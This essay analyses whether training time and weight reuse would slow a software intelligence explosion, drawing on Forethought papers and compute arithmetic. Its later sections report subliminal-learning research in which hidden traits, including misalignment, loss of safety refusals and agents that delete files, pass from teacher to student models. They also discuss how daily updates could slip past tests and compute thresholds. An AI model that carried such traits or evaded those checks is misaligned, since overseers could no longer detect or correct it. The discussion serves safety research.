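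A simple version of their reasoning shows what would happen in an explosion. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change the algorithm during the run. Every day of waiting shortens the run but makes the remaining days more productive. If the value of a day's training grows at a rate $g$, a run of length $L$ achieves an amount proportional to

$$L e^{-gL},$$

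which is largest when $L = 1/g$. If only software is improving, and its efficiency doubles every $d$ days, the best length is $d/\ln 2$, or about $1.44d$. For a doubling time of 35 days, that is 50 days, half as long as the spreadsheet's initial run. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, the best length halves, just as the theoretical argument assumes.

This gives developers a reason to shorten their training runs during an explosion, but they might not do so until software progress had already sped up. Today's long runs are compatible with both of Davidson's estimates, because software is still improving much more slowly than the spreadsheet assumes.

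### How short could a run be?

A developer can shorten a training run by using more chips, if it has enough of them. In the Transformer article, an Epoch AI researcher estimates that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of the year. Even if training scaled perfectly, halving the length of such a run would take at least 400,000 GPUs, about four fifths of OpenAI's total. In a software intelligence explosion, where the supply of chips is fixed, those GPUs would have to come from research or from running the AI researchers.

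More efficient algorithms avoid this problem, but some save time more easily than others. An update to the weights can't start until the previous one finishes. In a 100-day run with 500,000 updates (an invented figure), each update takes about 17 seconds. If a better algorithm learns equally well from half as much text, the run needs half as many updates and finishes in half the time on the same chips. If it allows a model half the size to learn from the same text, the number of updates stays the same. To halve the training time, the developer then has to finish each update in half the time, which means spreading less work across the same number of chips.

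Shortening a training run by adding chips gets harder as the work on each chip shrinks, because the time spent passing data between chips doesn't shrink at the same rate. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size they bring diminishing returns. The minimum length of a run therefore depends on which algorithms AI researchers discover, and it seems optimistic to assume that training time would keep halving over many rounds.

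After pretraining each generation, the developer also has to do post-training, test the model and decide whether it is safe to use. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) explicitly assumes that the developer never pauses to let people understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risks. If people took a week to approve each generation, there couldn't be a new one every day, even if training took only a day.

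### Retraining in Forethought's later models

The same paper, published in August 2025, explains where the figure of five doublings comes from. It uses

$$\frac{1}{N} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

Here $r$ is how many times software doubles when the total research effort doubles, and $p$ is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers working in parallel doubles. Progress accelerates only if $r$ is greater than 1. With $r = 2.5$ and $p = 0.3$, $N$ is 5.6, which Forethought rounds to five.

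An $r$ of 2.5 is close to the median for cases where progress accelerates, but the median across all cases is 1.2. At that value $N$ is 20, so adding one doubling for retraining would lengthen the explosion by 5%. At the fastest end of the paper's ranges, with $r = 3.6$ and $p = 0.6$, $N$ is 2.3 and the increase is 43%. The extreme case in which $N$ goes from 1 to 2 lies outside these ranges.

Forethought ran many simulations with different values and tested the effect of retraining by replacing $N$ with $N + 1$. The table shows the probability that several years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, would happen in a shorter period.

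| Progress | Time available | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Accounting for retraining seems to make rapid progress slightly more likely, even though retraining should cause a delay. This is probably because the adjustment also makes slowdowns gentler. When progress slows, the developer has time for longer training runs, so in the model, progress slows less. Progress slows from the start in about 40% of the simulations, and in the rest it slows later as software approaches its limits. Differences of one or two percentage points could also be random variation.

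These results don't refute the spreadsheet, because the simulations never make the developer wait for a long initial run. In the median case, software doubles every 11 days once AI has taken over research, so it would double eight times during a three-month run. Forethought writes that its estimate of the initial pace already accounts for training time. But one method behind that estimate is a growth formula with no term for training time, and it isn't clear how far the other methods, mostly surveys and interviews with researchers, allow for it.

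The estimate may also understate how much software progress it takes to shorten a training run. In this paper's units, software has recently doubled every three months, but training efficiency has doubled every six. Halving a run's compute without making the model worse would therefore take about two software doublings instead of one. That would raise the total from five doublings to seven rather than six, a delay of 40% instead of 20%. The difference is still small compared with the uncertainty about $N$ itself.

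Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a similar argument about data, though it doesn't model training time. AI systems will eventually have to create better training data than people can provide, which could make every step of progress take, say, 50% longer. If each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, it still will be. This reasoning applies to retraining only if training runs shorten in proportion to the research. A run fixed at three months would add 25% to a step with a year of research, but 300% to a step with a month of it.

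The paper also raises a problem with repeatedly shortening runs. Some algorithms work better when a model trains with more compute and data, so Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve $r$, from 1.2 to 0.6 using the earlier paper's median, and could prevent an explosion. Shortening runs on a fixed set of chips would even reduce the compute used in each run. After three halvings of training time, each run would use an eighth as many FLOP, and algorithms that depend on scale might lose some of their benefit.

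The evidence for accelerating progress is also disputed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that current estimates of $r$ rely on flawed data and models. It roughly estimates that a shortage of compute for experiments cuts the returns to research by about a factor of three, to below 1. At that level, software progress would slow even if training a new model took no time.

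## Could reusing weights remove that delay?

A developer that started each generation of AI from the previous one's weights would have less training to repeat. Two examples with invented numbers show how much this might help.

### What a shorter training run would save

Suppose a developer spends nine months on research and then three on training. AI later makes the research ten times faster, but training a model from scratch still takes three months.

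| Research | Training | Full cycle | Saving from shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | None |
| 9 months | 1.5 months | 10.5 months | 12.5% |
| 0.9 months | 3 months | 3.9 months | None |
| 0.9 months | 1.5 months | 2.4 months | 38% |
| 0.9 months | 0.3 months | 1.2 months | 69% |

When research takes nine months, training takes a quarter of the cycle, so halving it shortens the cycle by only an eighth. Once research takes 0.9 months, training takes 77% of the cycle, and shortening it matters much more. If reuse saved 35% of the training time, as stacking did in Du and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter test, the cycle would shrink by 27%, from 3.9 months to 2.85.

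A fixed percentage saving shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. If reuse always halves a three-month run, no cycle can take less than a month and a half, however fast research becomes. Cycles can keep getting shorter only if each training run is also shorter than the last.

The example assumes that research stops during training. If the two overlap completely, the slower one determines the length of the cycle. Shortening the training run then saves no time if research takes nine months, but if research takes 0.9 months, halving the run halves the cycle.

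The saving in time probably matters more than the saving in compute. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, most AI research and development compute already goes to producing data and internal research rather than to final training runs. Reducing the compute used in final runs would therefore add less to research than one might expect.

### How quickly old training loses its value

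Suppose pretraining efficiency has doubled three times since the developer trained its current model. The developer could then rebuild that model with an eighth of the original compute. A new run as large as the old one would supply eight times the old run's effective compute, and keeping the old model would raise that to nine times. So reuse could replace at most an eighth of the new run.

| Doublings since the old run | Cost of rebuilding the old model | Time, if efficiency doubles every 8 months | Time, if it doubles every month |
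|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of the original | 8 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2 years | 3 months |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3 years and 4 months | 5 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson (2025) cite this estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and suggest that efficiency might double every month or two once AI can do all AI research. If it doubled every month, a model that took three months to train could be matched three months later with one eighth of the compute.

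Reuse would then do little for the fast cycle in the first example. If pretraining efficiency doubled three times between generations, keeping the old weights would save an eighth of a three-month run, or about 11 days, which would shorten the cycle by 10%. The old training loses value faster as pretraining algorithms improve faster, so reuse would help least in an explosion driven by better pretraining.

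The example adds old and new training together, as Davidson's spreadsheet for Forethought does. This may overstate the benefit of reusing weights, because a heavily trained old model can make the new one learn more slowly. It can also understate the benefit if the old model has learned something that would be hard to teach through new training, such as skills from data the developer no longer has.

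Growing the model within a single run, as in LongCat-Flash, avoids the problem because better algorithms would speed up training both before and after the growth step. The percentage saved therefore needn't fall from one generation to the next. But this reduces the compute a fresh run needs without preserving anything from the previous generation.

### Progress that needs no new pretraining

The example also assumes that progress comes from better pretraining. Much of it could instead come from methods that let the old weights remain useful. Eth and Davidson point to prompting, short rounds of fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work with other copies of itself. They cite an analysis which found that one such improvement often helps as much in a particular domain as training with five times the compute, and occasionally as much as a hundred times.

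Developers can also make a finished model cheaper or faster to run. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate that the amount of text a language model can process per dollar, at a given level of performance, has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of this. On a fixed supply of chips, a model that runs twice as efficiently can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, even if it has learned nothing new.

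DeepSeek's post-training for V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. If time were proportional to cost, a developer that repeated only post-training would have a cycle close to the 1.2 months in the last row of the first table, instead of 3.9 months.

That advantage may shrink. Eth and Davidson note that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, hint at a longer fine-tuning phase that contributes more to a model's abilities. Reusing the old base model doesn't shorten this phase. If fine-tuning came to take months, it could cause about the same delay as pretraining does now.

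When a developer does need more pretraining, it can use the previous generation as the source model. It doesn't have to train a separate one, because it needed the previous generation for research anyway. Some copies can continue that research while the developer grows or retrains another.

A software intelligence explosion might not require large growth steps. Under the square rule, a model twice the size takes four times the compute to train. With a fixed supply of chips, developers could get that compute only by training for longer or leaving less for research. They might therefore keep models near their current size, at least until better algorithms reduce how much text models need. Continued pretraining would then matter more than growth, and Liew and Kato found only a weak slowdown in models that stayed the same size.

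### Obstacles to reusing one model for many generations

The growth results look less favourable if models have to become much larger. Doubling is the most reliable step, and a hundredfold increase would take about seven doublings. Mallik and colleagues tested only single steps and left the best schedule for repeated growth to future work.

No published work has tested a long chain in which each finished frontier model becomes the source for the next. Tele-FLM-1T and the 70-billion-parameter model from Wang, Ding and colleagues each grew only twice. OpenAI Five was modified more than 20 times, and a version trained from scratch eventually beat it.

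Inefficiencies too small to notice in one step could also compound over a chain. If each step raised the compute needed to reach a given loss by 5% (another invented figure), seven steps would raise it by 41%. A developer would have to train a comparable model from scratch to detect the increase.

Most of the slowdown in learning may come in the first generation, with later generations adding little. Under Liew and Kato's stacking law, training on ten times as much text removes 19% of the token-dependent loss after a random start, but only 6% after growth from a source trained on 15 trillion tokens. If five generations of that length had the same effect as one run of 75 trillion tokens, the 6% would fall only to about 5%. This is a long extrapolation from a law fitted to single growth steps.

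Weights are harder to reuse when the new model has a different design. Forethought expects that an AI pushing research well beyond today's methods would invent techniques as important as mixtures of experts and sparse attention, and probably some as important as the transformer. Developers have added both experts and sparse attention to already trained models. But after a change as large as the one from earlier networks to the transformer, they might only be able to train the new model on the old one's outputs.

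Forethought describes a related problem with what AI researchers would know. Current models learned about transformers from a vast amount of human writing, but no such material would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. A developer would have to generate it or avoid some promising techniques. A developer with old weights faces a similar choice between training from scratch and keeping to designs that fit those weights. Keeping to those designs might shorten each cycle, but the developer might also miss better ones.

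How soon this would matter depends on how quickly AI finds new designs, which is disputed. In the Transformer article, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that even a very good automated researcher would be relatively poor at inventing new paradigms. Davidson expects AI to quickly find more efficient ways of learning. If Reed is right, old weights would remain compatible for longer, but slow progress on new designs would also make a rapid explosion less likely.

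Eth and Davidson's main answer to the training delay, as in Davidson's note, is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which doesn't require reusing weights. In their example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. With the full factor of 30, the developer could rebuild the old system in about two days, so keeping the old weights would save very little.

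They allow, however, that every approach without long training runs might fail, or might not sustain progress for long enough.

### What laboratories and forecasters have said

AI companies have publicly described automated research more clearly than how the resulting models would be trained. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision and allows "iterative improvements". Each improvement could involve a fresh training run, continued training or a change to the software around the model, so the goal doesn't commit OpenAI to continuous training.

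The same caution applies to two remarks that Transformer quotes, because both are about AI helping to build AI, not about one model's weights continuing to improve without a restart. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", and in 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Developers still mostly update models intermittently. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that they do post-training in large blocks before deploying a model, then freeze its weights. Telling a deployed chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights.

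*AI 2027* goes much further, describing developers who gradually move to continuous learning, adding another round of fine-tuning to the same model every week and eventually every day. *AI 2027* offers this scenario as a prediction but calls it one of many possible futures. It isn't evidence that any laboratory has a method that would work at that pace. The continuous retraining in Davidson's spreadsheet is also an assumption, chosen to explore how fast progress could be.

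Another possibility is that models won't need continuous weight updates. *The next paradigm* sets out the argument that a model could learn a job from its context, meaning the text it can draw on while answering. If six months of work experience fitted into that context, the model could use it without further training. This would reduce the need for retraining to learn on the job, but a developer would still have to train any new design its AI researchers invented.

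### Hidden traits and a shared starting point

Reusing weights also affects safety. A model built from old weights starts with any unwanted behaviour they produce, and later training may not remove it. An old model can also influence its successor by writing the successor's training data. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest this influence is often strongest when the two models have a common origin.

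Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed answers that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* why Cloud's team thought a shared starting point might be necessary. Under certain conditions, a student with the same initial weights as the teacher moves towards the teacher when trained on its outputs, and the effect didn't appear between models that started from different random weights.

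Tang and colleagues tested this in finer detail with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student had a higher probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal than every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table also gives the median increase in that probability among the students that exceeded every control. "Different data" means the same text in a different order for Pythia, and a different collection of text for OLMo.

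| Teacher and student | Pythia: share above all controls | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: share above all controls | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

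Traits can therefore pass between models that started from different weights, but they passed far more strongly between copies of the same trained model. Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. A warm-started model shares more than that with its source, because it starts from the source's trained weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation in which a trait corresponds to a direction in the numbers that pass through a model's layers. Pushing a model in that direction makes it better at predicting text from a copy of itself that has the trait, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. This works less reliably on text from another model, because part of the direction is specific to the model that produced it.

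Tang and colleagues also tried teachers and students from different points in one model's pretraining, which is closer to an old model teaching its successor. They made one teacher from Pythia's 85,000-step copy, and its numbers gave later copies a stronger preference than they gave the 85,000-step copy itself. A successor that has trained for longer therefore isn't necessarily safer from its predecessor's traits.

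Students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage when they learned from its full probabilities instead of its numbers. The smallest Pythia model also passed its preference to every larger one tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Starting the next generation from random weights would remove the direct inheritance, but it wouldn't guarantee protection if the old model still acted as a teacher.

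The training method also affects how strongly hidden traits pass from teacher to student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a student was trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, but 87% of the time when it learned through the smallest low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that limits how training can change the model. Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect. Frequent, deliberately small updates may therefore be a poor way to keep hidden traits out.

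The 3% result also isn't evidence that full training is safe. Feng and colleagues found that more unique examples strengthened the transfer, and that training all the weights needed far more data than training a small adapter. Continued pretraining can use billions of tokens, though usually only some of them come from the model's predecessor.

Most of these experiments test harmless preferences in small models, and none measures whether a trait survives growth or long further pretraining. Some traits could fade the way models forget old text. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student, and *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* lists others involving the loss of safety refusals and agents that tended to delete files.

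### Testing a model that never stops training

A developer could test every new version for inherited traits, but obvious questions don't always reveal them. When Feng and colleagues asked students for their favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", the name of their model family, but still brought up the teacher's favourite animal in answers to everyday questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training could also strengthen related traits, sometimes more than the teacher's own trait. Checking only for a known fault could therefore miss a related one.

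A developer would need to examine the old model's training data as well as test its behaviour. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, teacher models with similar preference scores passed on very different amounts of the preference, depending on how their training documents had expressed it.

Going back to an earlier base model, as OpenAI reportedly plans to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, can't remove a fault that model already had. Training from scratch discards those weights, although the same data or training method could produce the fault again.

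Separate training runs also give companies convenient times to test their systems. Eth and Davidson recommend testing how well a system can automate AI research, both before training and before deployment. They also propose that companies measure software progress continuously, share the results with trusted outsiders and refuse to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate, without extra protection. A company that starts a large run every year can easily schedule the tests before training, but one that updates the same weights every day has to decide which changes are large enough to count as a new model.

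Limits based on compute have a similar weakness. If a safety rule applies only to single runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, a developer could do twenty updates of $10^{25}$ FLOP each without triggering it, even though the final model would have received twice the threshold in total. Regulators could close this gap by counting all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train any source weights. They would still need to measure ability, because better algorithms let a developer get more from the same compute.

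One practical solution is to test on preset dates, after a fixed amount of training, or after a measured gain in ability. The developer would freeze a copy for the tests while training continued on another. But if the tests took a week and the weights changed daily, the results would apply to a version that was already a week old. A developer that used only tested versions for the next round of research would have to hold each one back until its tests finished, which would restore part of the delay that reuse had removed.
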